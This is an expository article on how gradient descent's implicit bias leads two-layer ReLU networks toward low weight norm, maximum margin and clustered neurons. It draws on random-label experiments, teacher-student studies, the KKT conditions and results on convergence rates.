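# How gradient descent selects neural networks with low weight norm and clustered weights: theory and teacher-student experiments

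## Why the training data do not determine the network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights so that the function reproduces a set of labelled examples. When the weights outnumber the examples, many settings usually reproduce the labels perfectly, and those settings can give different outputs for other inputs. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some of these perfect fits rather than others when no penalty in its objective favours them. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as the global minimum that an algorithm such as gradient descent reaches. Researchers have looked for this bias in the overall size of the trained weights and in whether the neurons' weight vectors cluster around a few directions.

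Much of the theory concerns the two-layer ReLU network, which has a single hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x), with σ(z) = max(0, z).

The input x is a list of d numbers. Neuron j multiplies each entry by the matching entry of its weight vector w_j, adds the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. It is therefore active on one side of a plane through the origin and inactive on the other, and its activation pattern is the set of training inputs on the active side. The output weights a_j combine the neurons' outputs into f(x). Leaky ReLU networks replace σ with max(z, αz), for some α between 0 and 1, so a neuron still responds weakly on its inactive side. In two-class classification, the labels are y = +1 and y = −1, and the sign of f(x) is the prediction.

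A loss function measures how well the network fits the data. Numerical targets usually use the squared loss, ½(f(x) − y)². Two-class problems often use the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which approaches zero as y f(x) grows but never reaches it, or the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero once y f(x) reaches 1. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from one or a few examples at a time. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, where the weights follow a continuous path that is easier to analyse. In a ReLU network, an example x changes w_j only if neuron j is active on x, and the change is then in the direction of x or −x.

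Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source. Only test error measures whether the network has generalised.

### Fitting random labels

Classical statistical learning theory bounds the gap between training error and test error by the capacity of the function class, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. For neural networks, capacity grows with the number of weights, so the theory gives no guarantee for a network with far more weights than examples. Such networks were traditionally expected to overfit.

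Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that the number of weights explains little about how well a network generalizes. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 held-out images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, keeping the networks and training settings the same. The images no longer predicted their labels, so test accuracy had to fall to 10 per cent, the level of guessing, but training accuracy hardly changed. The table gives their results without weight decay (a penalty on the squared weight norm) or random cropping of the images.

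| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The last row is for a two-layer ReLU network with ten outputs and about 24 weights per training image. The effect also held on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy there on random labels.

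Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs in d dimensions. The construction projects the inputs onto a line chosen so that no two land on the same point. It then sets the thresholds so that each neuron switches on just before its own point along the line. The first output weight sets the network's output at the first point, the second corrects the output at the second point without changing the first, and so on. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 102,000 weights, with one hidden neuron per training image. A slightly wider network could have zero training error and still mislabel every held-out image.

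Random-label experiments show that training is not confined to a small, simple part of what the architecture can express. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why. If the reachable functions formed a class of low capacity, training error and test error would stay close together, so the high test error on random labels would have come with a high training error. Instead, the training error was almost zero. Explicit penalties do not explain generalisation either, since weight decay raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75 to 86.03 per cent. The explanation has to involve which function training reaches for given labels, which cannot be learned by counting the functions it could reach.

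### Norm instead of size

Two years earlier, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro had come to a similar view in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) by widening two-layer ReLU networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 32 hidden neurons were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling beyond that width, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples. The same happened on CIFAR-10, and neither experiment used explicit regularisation. The classical account predicts that the extra neurons should harm test error, since they could not improve the fit.

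Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether wider networks generalised better only because they could express the true rule more accurately. They trained a very small network, with 4 hidden neurons for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and replaced every label with that network's output. A network of that size could then express the rule exactly, so extra width offered no gain in expressive power. Test error still fell as width grew, even when they randomised 5 per cent of the labels.

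They proposed that the norm of the weights, not their number, limits what a trained network can do. They argued from the simpler case of a two-layer network without the ReLU, which is a product of two matrices. Limiting the width limits the rank of the product. One can instead leave the width free and limit the sum of squared entries in the two factors, which was already a successful method with its own guarantees of generalisation. Extra width then does no harm and can even allow a fit with a lower norm. For real networks they offered this as a conjecture, and said they did not know what the hidden measure of complexity was. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea back to a 1996 result by Peter Bartlett, which showed that a network's complexity is controlled by the magnitude of its weights rather than their number.

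Early evidence showed that a lower norm does not always mean a lower test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST with a kernel method, a linear model on transformed inputs, and chose the solution with the lowest norm among those that fit the training data perfectly. Its norm was about 220 and its test error 1.2 per cent. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 while the test error halved. Because the two fits used different representations of the images, the result is evidence against using the norm to compare any two models, more than against its role in choosing among fits of one model. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model, as distinct from a class of models, with good generalisation, so calling a low-norm network "simple" does not yet explain its test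 error.

### Teachers and students

Nobody can write down the correct function for labelling photographs, so it is hard to tell what a network trained on them has found. The teacher-student method avoids this problem by having the experimenter choose the function, called the teacher. The experimenter uses the teacher to label inputs, then trains a second network, the student, on the labelled inputs alone. Neyshabur and colleagues' relabelled data are an example. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, credit physicists of the mid-1990s with pioneering this method for studying two-layer networks.

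In a teacher-student experiment, if the inputs follow a simple distribution such as the Gaussian, one can often calculate the student's average error over all possible inputs without a test sample. The smallest network that can compute the target is also known by construction, as Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*. And one can compare the student's weight vectors with the teacher's to see what each neuron does. In Sandbrink and colleagues' experiments, a student succeeds when each teacher neuron has at least one matching student neuron. Having enough neurons does not guarantee this, because two student neurons can settle on the same teacher neuron and leave another unmatched. The drawback of these experiments is that the target is much simpler than anything in a photograph.

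"Overparameterised" can mean that a student has more neurons than its teacher requires, or that it has more weights than there are training examples. Huang and colleagues warn against mixing the two meanings. For example, a student with 4 neurons and 20 inputs has 84 weights. If it trains on 2,000 examples from a teacher that 2 neurons can express, it is overparameterised only in the first sense.

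The first sense is already enough to leave the weights undetermined. Take a linear teacher, y = w·x. A ReLU student can represent it exactly, because

w·x = σ(w·x) − σ(−w·x).

Whichever sign w·x has, one of the two terms vanishes and the other supplies the right value. So two neurons suffice, one along w and one directly opposite. Now let the input be a pair of numbers (p, q) and let the teacher return p. The identity gives p = σ(p) − σ(−p). But p is also the average of p + cq and p − cq for any number c, and applying the identity to each of these gives

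p = ½ [σ(p + cq) − σ(−p − cq) + σ(p − cq) − σ(−p + cq)].

This student has four neurons, and none of them points along the teacher's direction unless c is zero. All four are 45 degrees from it when c = 1, and the angle grows as c increases. Changing c does not change the student's output for any input.

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, worked out the complete set of such solutions. They start from σ(z) = (z + |z|)/2, which splits each neuron into a linear part and a V-shaped part. In an exact fit, the linear parts must add up to the teacher, and the V-shaped parts must cancel separately on every line through the origin. With two neurons, this forces both onto the teacher's line. With four or more, there are infinitely many exact fits whose neurons point in other directions. These fits all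 give the same output on every input, so more data cannot distinguish them. The loss cannot distinguish them either, because its gradient is zero at every exact fit, so SGD started at any one of them would stay there.

Even more networks are consistent with a finite training set, because a student can match the teacher on the training points and differ from it elsewhere. In *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021) trained a leaky ReLU network of 100 neurons on points in the plane that a straight line can separate. The learned boundary between the classes was almost straight when the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.001 and visibly bent when the standard deviation was 30.

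### Two measures of simplicity

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared trained weights. Doubling w_j and halving a_j leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged, so a neuron's contribution to the squared norm depends on how its weight is split between the layers. The contribution is smallest when |a_j| equals the length of w_j, and is then twice the product of the two. For the teacher that returns p, the two-neuron fit has a squared norm of 4 after balancing. The four-neuron fits have 4 divided by the cosine of their angle to the teacher's line, or about 5.7 at 45 degrees and 8 at 60. Their norms are higher because their weights also have components perpendicular to that line, which cancel in the output. Tsikouras and colleagues proved that, at any width, the fits with the lowest norm are those whose active neurons all lie on the teacher's line.

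For classification with the cross-entropy loss, the raw norm is not very informative. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all the weights lowers the loss further, so the norm keeps growing during training. A more useful measure is the normalised margin, which is the smallest value of y f(x) over the training set divided by a power of the norm that cancels the scaling. Sarussi and colleagues train only the hidden layer, so doubling the weights doubles the output, and they divide by the norm itself. When both layers are trained, doubling the weights quadruples the output, so the divisor is the squared norm. A network with a large normalised margin can separate the classes by a given margin with a small weight norm. If the label is the sign of p, the 60-degree fit has half the normalised margin of the aligned fit, although the two make identical predictions.

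To measure clustering, Sarussi and colleagues divide the neurons by the sign of their output weight, average the weight vectors in each group, and record the radius r, the largest distance from any vector to its group's average. Because r grows with the weights, the more informative measure is r divided by the distance between the two averages.

When the groups are not known in advance, clustering can be measured with angles, as Brutzkus and Globerson (2018) did in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* They trained a convolutional network on 6,000 MNIST images. Its first layer had 120 filters, each a vector of nine weights that the network applies to every small patch of the image. They rescaled the filters to equal length, sorted them into four clusters with the k-means algorithm, and measured the angle from each filter to the nearest cluster centre. They repeated this with random filters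 for comparison, because k-means will find four centres in any set of vectors. Most of the trained filters lay at a small angle to their centre, and the distribution of angles differed markedly from the random one. When the teacher is linear, no clustering algorithm is necessary, and Tsikouras and colleagues report the largest angle between any neuron and the teacher direction that matches its output sign.

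Neither measure implies the other. Splitting a neuron into a thousand copies that point the same way and share its output does not change the lowest achievable norm. The 60-degree fit consists of four perfectly tight clusters but has twice the necessary squared norm.

In his talk *On the implicit bias of SGD in deep learning* on 20 October 2021, Amir Globerson of Tel Aviv University claimed that gradient descent leads to simpler models, meaning ones with a lower weight norm and, "in some cases", clustered weight vectors. He drew on three families of teacher-student experiments, in which ReLU networks learn linear teachers, networks learn Boolean functions (rules that combine true-or-false inputs), and convolutional networks learn to detect patterns.

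## How classification training selects low-norm weights

Training a classifier makes its weights larger, which seems to contradict a preference for low norm. Under the cross-entropy (logistic) loss, the weights keep growing even after the network classifies every training example correctly. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data) without explicit regularisation. The table shows the norm of the last layer.

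| Epoch | Norm | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The loss on held-out images more than doubled, even though the network misclassified a smaller share of them. Larger weights produce larger outputs, so each remaining mistake adds more to the loss. The experiment is only weak evidence that long training helps, because validation error barely changed after epoch 2,000.

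Comparing networks at a common scale resolves the contradiction. Multiplying all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive number does not change the sign of its output, so only the direction of the weights affects its predictions. "Low norm" therefore means the smallest norm with which a network can reach margin 1, meaning y f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) shows that, among networks rescaled to margin 1, the one with the smallest norm has the largest normalised margin. Let θ be the list of all trained weights, and let the margin q be the smallest value of y f(x) over the training set. Suppose that multiplying θ by c multiplies the output by c^L. Dividing θ by q^(1/L) then brings the margin to 1 and the norm to ‖θ‖/q^(1/L). This norm equals the normalised margin, q/‖θ‖^L, raised to the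 power −1/L, so a larger normalised margin always gives a smaller norm. For example, if L = 2, ‖θ‖ = 10 and q = 25, the normalised margin is 0.25 and the rescaled network has norm 2.

### The linear case

A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x. Two of the points in an illustration by Soudry and colleagues are x_1 = (0.5, 1.5) and x_2 = (1.5, 0.5), both with label +1. The weight vectors (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both reach margin 1 on these points, but their norms are 2 and about 0.71. No vector that reaches margin 1 has a smaller norm than the second, because adding the requirements w·x_1 ≥ 1 and w·x_2 ≥ 1 shows that the entries of w must sum to at least 1, and (0.5, 0.5) is the shortest vector with that property.

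Gradient descent finds this direction although nothing in the loss mentions the norm. For large outputs the logistic loss is almost exactly exp(−w·x), and the calculation is easier with that exponential loss. Each step then adds to w a small multiple of

exp(−w·x_1) x_1 + exp(−w·x_2) x_2.

At w = (2, 0) the two exponentials are 0.37 and 0.05. The first is larger because x_1 is closer to being misclassified. The weighted sum is (0.26, 0.58), so the second entry of w grows more than twice as fast as the first, and w turns towards the diagonal.

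The imbalance between near and far points grows as w gets longer. Suppose the example had a third point, (2, 2), which is twice as far from the best boundary as the other two. When w has grown to (5, 5), the third point's exponential is about 22,000 times smaller than theirs. Eventually only the points closest to the boundary, the support vectors, influence w. From then on, w grows by adding positive multiples of the support vectors, and its earlier value becomes negligible in comparison. In the example, (0.5, 0.5) = ¼x_1 + ¼x_2.

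A vector of this kind satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are the first-order conditions for a minimum under constraints. Here they require that

- every training example has y_i w·x_i ≥ 1;
- w is the sum of λ_i y_i x_i over the training examples, with no λ_i below zero;
- λ_i is zero whenever y_i w·x_i is greater than 1.

For a linear classifier the minimisation problem is convex, so any point that meets these conditions is the global optimum. Soudry and colleagues proved that, on any data a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent with a small enough step size follows

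w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder,

where ŵ is the lowest-norm vector with margin 1. The starting point does not matter. For almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded, so the direction of w approaches that of ŵ with an error proportional to 1/log t. The loss falls much faster, as 1/t.

Duplicating an example shows where the slow part comes from. Suppose x_1 appears twice in the training set. The requirements are the same, so ŵ doesn't change, but x_1 now contributes twice to every step. The contributions balance when 2 exp(−w·x_1) = exp(−w·x_2), which happens when the second entry of w exceeds the first by ln 2, or 0.69. That gap persists while both entries keep growing. Under gradient flow from zero, w is still about 4 degrees from the diagonal at time 1,000 and 2.5 degrees from it at time 1 million, when the loss is only about 0.0000005.

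The result depends on the algorithm and the loss. In Soudry and colleagues' experiments, adding momentum did not change the limit. Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, had not reached the maximum-margin direction after 2 million epochs on a small dataset where gradient descent approached it. Soudry and colleagues also report later work in which losses with polynomial tails, which shrink more slowly than an exponential, led to other directions.

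### Networks with homogeneous outputs

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying its trained weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. The two-layer ReLU network has order 1 when training changes only the hidden layer and order 2 when it changes both layers. Deeper ReLU networks are also homogeneous if they have no biases, the constants that many networks add to each neuron's input.

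Lyu and Li extended the linear result to this class. Besides homogeneity, they assume a loss with an exponential tail, such as the cross-entropy loss, and a mild regularity condition that ReLU and leaky ReLU networks satisfy. They also assume that at some point the summed training loss falls below the loss of a single example with output zero, which is 1 for the exponential loss and ln 2 for the logistic loss. The network must then classify every example correctly, since one misclassified example would contribute at least that much loss. The theorem applies only after this point and doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

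The normalised margin can go down briefly during training, so Lyu and Li work with a smoothed version. For the exponential loss it is

log(1/loss) / ‖θ‖^L,

where the loss is the sum over all n examples. The numerator is close to the smallest output q, because the example with the smallest output dominates the sum. With three examples whose values of y f(x) are 5, 6 and 8, the loss is 0.0096 and log(1/loss) is 4.65, against a true minimum of 5. The difference is never more than log n, and dividing by the growing norm makes it vanish.

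Under gradient flow the smoothed margin never decreases. The reason is that the movement of θ has two parts, one that lengthens it and one that turns it. Lengthening raises log(1/loss) at least in proportion to ‖θ‖^L, so it cannot lower the ratio. Turning lowers the loss further without adding to the norm, so it raises the ratio. But the smoothed margin cannot rise forever, because the outputs of a network with norm 1 are bounded on a finite training set. There must therefore be ever later moments at which θ grows while barely turning. Lyu and Li showed that at such moments the direction of θ nearly satisfies the KKT conditions of the problem

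minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Lyu and Li concluded that every direction to which θ keeps returning is the direction of a KKT point. This left open whether θ settles on one direction, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that this cannot happen in networks built from standard pieces such as linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. They showed that the path traced by θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so it must converge. The proof holds for networks of any width. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the normalised margins of the individual images stabilised in a homogeneous version of AlexNet. They also stabilised in DenseNet, which the theorem does not cover because it has biases and skip connections.

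For ReLU networks, these theorems are about gradient flow. Lyu and Li prove a corresponding result for gradient descent with finite steps, but it requires the network's output to be twice differentiable in the weights, which rules out ReLU networks because the ReLU has a kink.

### From low norm to identical neurons

The KKT conditions also explain why neurons cluster. Suppose that training changes only the hidden layer, as in the networks of Sarussi and colleagues, where half the output weights are +v and the other half −v. In the linear case the conditions made w a sum of the vectors λ_i y_i x_i. In a network, the gradient of f(x_i) takes the place of x_i. For neuron j this gradient is a_j x_i if the neuron is active on x_i and zero if it is inactive. The condition therefore becomes

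w_j = a_j s_j, where s_j is the sum of λ_i y_i x_i over the inputs on which neuron j is active.

Each λ_i belongs to a training example and is the same for all neurons. Two neurons with the same activation pattern therefore have the same s_j, and if their output weights are also equal, their weight vectors are identical. If their output weights have the same sign but different sizes, the weight vectors are parallel and their lengths are proportional to |a_j|. The argument also works for leaky ReLU, except that inactive inputs are multiplied by α in the sum instead of dropping out.

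This limits the number of different neurons. In the plane, n inputs divide the possible directions of a weight vector into at most 2n sectors, each with its own activation pattern. With two possible output weights, there can be at most 4n distinct neurons, so a network of 1,000 neurons trained on ten points has at most 40 distinct ones. In high dimensions the limit is much weaker, because n linearly independent inputs allow all 2^n patterns. The neurons then form few clusters only if many of them share a pattern. For linear teachers, Sarussi and colleagues identify a condition on training under which all neurons with the same output sign share a pattern.

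The argument does not cover the case where an input lies exactly on the boundary between a neuron's active and inactive sides. The ReLU has no unique slope there, and the KKT conditions allow any slope from 0 to 1, so two neurons can have different slopes and end up with different weights.

If two neurons have output weight 1 and are active on the same inputs, only the sum of their weight vectors affects the output on those inputs. If the sum has to be (2, 0), two copies of (1, 0) have a total squared norm of 2, while (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a total of 4. In general, the total squared norm of k vectors is k times the squared length of their average, plus the sum of their squared distances from it. With the sum fixed, any spread around the average increases the total squared norm.

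When both layers are trained, the quantity to minimise becomes the sum of |a_j|‖w_j‖, because a balanced neuron contributes 2|a_j|‖w_j‖ to the squared norm. This sum is the total length of the vectors a_j w_j. The table compares the quantities to minimise when the vectors a_j w_j of two neurons must add up to (2, 0).

| Contributions of the two neurons | Squared norm, output weights fixed at 1 | Sum of \|a_j\|‖w_j‖, both layers trained |
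|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 2 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 4 | 2.83 |

With a fixed output layer, the norm is lowest only when the neurons contribute equally. When both layers are trained, neurons that point in different directions still have a higher norm, but parallel neurons can split the contribution in any proportion without raising the norm, even if one neuron contributes everything.

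The KKT conditions lead to the same conclusion. They still give w_j = a_j s_j, and the condition for the output weight adds a_j = w_j·s_j. Substituting the first into the second gives a_j = a_j‖s_j‖², so s_j must have length 1 for every neuron with a_j ≠ 0. Neurons with the same pattern and output sign are parallel, but the conditions don't determine their sizes.

### KKT points that are not optimal

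In the linear case, a KKT point is always the lowest-norm solution. For ReLU networks, the constraints are not convex, and *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows that gradient flow can end at a KKT point that is not even a local optimum.

In their example, both layers of a two-neuron network are trained on two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. Suppose the first neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive output weight, and the second starts inactive on both. The second neuron's gradient is zero, so its weights never change, and the first neuron has to produce both outputs. The inputs point in almost opposite directions, so the first neuron can use only the small component they share, and its direction converges to (0, 1). Scaled to margin 1, it has w_1 = (0, 2) and a_1 = 2, for a squared norm of 8.

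Using one neuron for each input would give a much smaller norm. Each neuron would point along its own input and have |a_j|‖w_j‖ = 0.97, for a total squared norm of about 3.9. Even a small change reduces the norm. With w_1 = (0.05, 1.8), a_1 = 2, w_2 = (−0.45, 0) and a_2 = 0.45, both outputs are still 1 and the squared norm is about 7.6. Gradient flow cannot make this change because it would have to start with the inactive neuron. Vardi and colleagues note that the gap can be arbitrarily large. For inputs (1, h) and (−1, h), the single neuron has |a_1|‖w_1‖ = 1/h, while with two neurons the sum of |a_j|‖w_j‖ can always be kept below 2.

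Vardi and colleagues stress that this failure has a constant probability under standard random initialisation, but the probability is small for these two inputs. A neuron whose weight vector has a random direction is active on both inputs about 8 per cent of the time and inactive on both equally often. Either neuron can be the active one, but its output weight must be positive, so about 0.6 per cent of initialisations meet the conditions for failure. The failure also becomes rarer as the network gets wider. For each input, a network of 50 neurons would almost always have some neurons with positive output weights that start active on that input alone.

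Training can also miss the lowest norm when every neuron is in use. In a second example, four neurons start exactly aligned with four inputs, (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), all with label +1. They stay aligned, and at margin 1 their squared norm is 8. Two neurons along (1, 1) and (−1, −1) could reach the same margin with a squared norm of 5.7. This starting point is very unusual because each neuron has two inputs exactly on its boundary. If no input lies on any neuron's boundary at the KKT point, Vardi and colleagues prove that the point is at least a local optimum for a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights. Convolutional networks lack this guarantee because they share weights.

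The derivation of identical neurons still holds, because it uses only the KKT conditions. A network can have a much higher norm than necessary and still consist of neurons that coincide whenever they share a pattern and an output weight. The best solution can also have more than one cluster for the same output sign. In the first example, its two neurons both have positive output weights but point about 152 degrees apart.

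In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) proved that training both layers of an infinitely wide two-layer network leads to the global maximum margin under the variation norm. Up to a constant factor, the variation norm of a function is the smallest sum of |a_j|‖w_j‖ with which a two-layer network of any width can represent it. They describe the network by the distribution of its neurons instead of a list of them. The result requires the initial neurons to cover every direction. If they all start at the same point, they move together and remain a single neuron, which is usually not the optimum.

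The theorem also assumes that the distribution of neuron directions converges, and it gives no convergence rate in the number of neurons or steps. The main proof needs a smoother activation than ReLU, such as the squared ReLU, and the extension to ReLU rests on an assumption that Chizat and Bach call arguably too strong. Their experiments with 1,000 ReLU neurons agree with the theory. The variation norm favours solutions with few distinct neurons, and the learned boundaries in the plane consisted of straight pieces. When they trained only the output layer, which leaves the neurons' directions fixed, the boundaries were smooth and the test error in higher dimensions was larger.

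### How long it takes

Margin theorems describe a limit, and training can be far from it after any practical number of steps. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, measured the delay in about the simplest ReLU classifier possible. The input is a single number, and the training set consists of x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The network is

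f(x) = σ(w_1x + b_1) − σ(w_2x + b_2),

and gradient descent trains all four numbers under the exponential loss. Here "margin" means the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. The best boundary is at x = 0, with a margin of 1.

Once the loss is low enough, each neuron ends up active on only one of the examples. The first neuron's weight and bias then increase by equal amounts at every step, so w_1 − b_1 stays constant. In the second neuron the bias rises as fast as the weight falls, so w_2 + b_2 stays constant. The boundary lies at

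x* = (b_2 − b_1)/(w_1 − w_2).

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like ln t, so the distance from the best boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved this rate for almost every starting point with a low enough loss. The limit also falls under the exception about boundaries, because each neuron's boundary passes exactly through the example on which it is inactive.

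At this rate, halving the remaining error requires squaring the number of steps. Take a step size of 0.05 and starting values w_1 = 2.8, w_2 = −0.2 and zero biases. The numerator approaches 1.3. Following the update rules gives these distances from the best boundary:

| Steps | Distance of the boundary from x = 0 | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 1 million | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 0.95 |

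Reaching a distance of 0.01 would take about 10^57 steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues' general lower bound for starts like this one guarantees only that the distance is at least 0.012 after a million steps, so the actual delay is much longer than their bound requires. With zero biases, the boundary starts at exactly x = 0, and the imbalance between the two weights then moves it away.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, which is true if the goal is an exact optimum. In this example, though, a million steps already give 89 per cent of the best margin, which may be enough for many purposes. The slow rate also depends on keeping the step size constant. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs, a constant step size gave a normalised margin of about 0.00018, while increasing the step size as the loss fell gave about 0.0012.

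The slow rate matters more for clustering. With a fixed output layer, two neurons that have the same output weight and the same activation pattern receive the same update at every step. The difference between their weight vectors therefore stays constant, and it becomes negligible only relative to their growing length. If that length grows like ln t, it is about 14 after a million steps. A starting difference of 0.001 is negligible by then, but a difference of 30 is still larger than the vectors' growth, and the length would take about 10^130 steps to reach ten times that difference. Sarussi and colleagues used these two values as initialisation scales and found an almost straight decision boundary at 0.001 and a bent one at 30. Whether clusters appear in a realistic training run thus depends on how close together the neurons already are when their activation patterns stop changing.

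## How neurons come to point in a few directions

Neurons can gather around a few directions long before the network fits its data. This early alignment requires small starting weights and happens while the network's output is still close to zero. It occurs with both the squared loss and the cross-entropy loss. Margin maximisation is a separate mechanism that begins only after the network classifies every example correctly, and it requires a loss with an exponential tail.

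### How one neuron turns and grows

Suppose gradient flow trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network on the average squared loss. The chain rule gives, for neuron j,

dw_j/dt = a_j D_j and da_j/dt = w_j·D_j,

where D_j is 1/n times the sum of (y_i − f(x_i)) x_i over the inputs on which neuron j is active. The other neurons affect neuron j only through f(x_i). If all the starting weights are tiny, f(x_i) is tinier still, because each neuron multiplies two small weights. The difference y_i − f(x_i) is then almost exactly y_i, and D_j becomes

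D(w_j) = 1/n times the sum of y_i x_i over the inputs on which neuron j is active.

This vector depends only on the neuron's own activation pattern, so each neuron moves independently of the others. The cross-entropy loss only scales the vector by ½, because its slope at zero output is −y_i/2.

The two equations also imply that a_j² − ‖w_j‖² never changes. Suppose it is zero at the start, so that |a_j| always equals the length r of w_j. The sign s of the output weight then stays the same too. Writing w_j as r times a unit vector u separates the motion into two parts:

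- direction: du/dt = s (D − (u·D) u)
- length: dr/dt = s r (u·D)

The length r does not appear in the first equation, so a neuron of length 0.000001 turns as fast as one of length 0.001. In the second equation, r grows at a rate proportional to r, so an aligned neuron grows exponentially.

As long as the activation pattern stays the same, D is a fixed vector. For a neuron with a positive output weight, every update adds a multiple of D to w_j. The part of w_j perpendicular to D keeps its size while the part along D grows, and this is what turns the neuron. Its angle φ to D obeys

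tan(φ/2) = tan(φ_0/2) exp(−‖D‖t),

where φ_0 is the starting angle. To turn from 60 degrees to 5 degrees, the neuron has to become only about ten times longer, whatever its starting length.

A neuron's weight vector has to grow from the initialisation scale, α, to a length of about 1 before it matters for the output. This takes a time of about ln(1/α)/‖D‖. The logarithm is 6.9 for α = 0.001 and 13.8 for α = 0.000001. Smaller starting weights therefore delay the fall in the loss without changing the turning time, so the neurons have longer to align before they start to affect one another.

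The same order of events appears in training with finite steps. When Tsikouras and colleagues trained 1,000 neurons with SGD on a linear teacher, the neurons first changed direction while the loss barely moved, and then the weights grew and the loss fell rapidly. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that, for gradient descent on a linear target, the number of steps alignment takes depends on the step size and the target but not on the initialisation scale.

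The turning time is independent of α only in networks of order 2. In a homogeneous network of order L, the gradient is proportional to α^(L−1) and the weights have length α, so they turn at a rate proportional to α^(L−2). When training changes only the hidden layer, the order is 1, so the turning time shrinks in proportion to α. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves a time scale of this kind for a two-neuron model. For deeper networks, the turning time grows as α shrinks, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) gives it as proportional to 1/α^(L−2). In every case, the weights turn while they are still about as small as at the start.

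### Two inputs, three directions

In this example, the input (1, 0) has label 1 and the input (0, 1) has label 2. A neuron is active on the first input if the first entry of its weight vector is positive, and on the second input if the second entry is positive. A random starting direction is equally likely to give each of the four activation patterns. The table shows what happens to neurons with a positive output weight. The last two columns show how long an aligned neuron takes to grow from α to length 1, assuming the network's output stays near zero.

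| Active on | D | Length of D | Turns towards | Growth time, α = 0.001 | Growth time, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | (0.5, 1) | 1.12 | (1, 2) | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Second only | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| First only | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | does not move | never | never |

Neurons with a negative output weight turn away from D and shrink, because both labels are positive. A thousand neurons that start in different directions therefore end up in three growing groups, plus some neurons that stay too small to affect the output much.

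All the neurons in the three growing groups come within 5 degrees of their final direction by time 6.3. The neurons active only on the first input turn slowest, because their D is the shortest. With α = 0.000001, no group reaches length 1 until well after time 6.3. With α = 0.001, the group along (1, 2) reaches length 1 at about that time, so the output is no longer negligible while the slowest neurons are still turning. Whether the initial weights are small enough for all these neurons to align first therefore depends on the data as well as on α.

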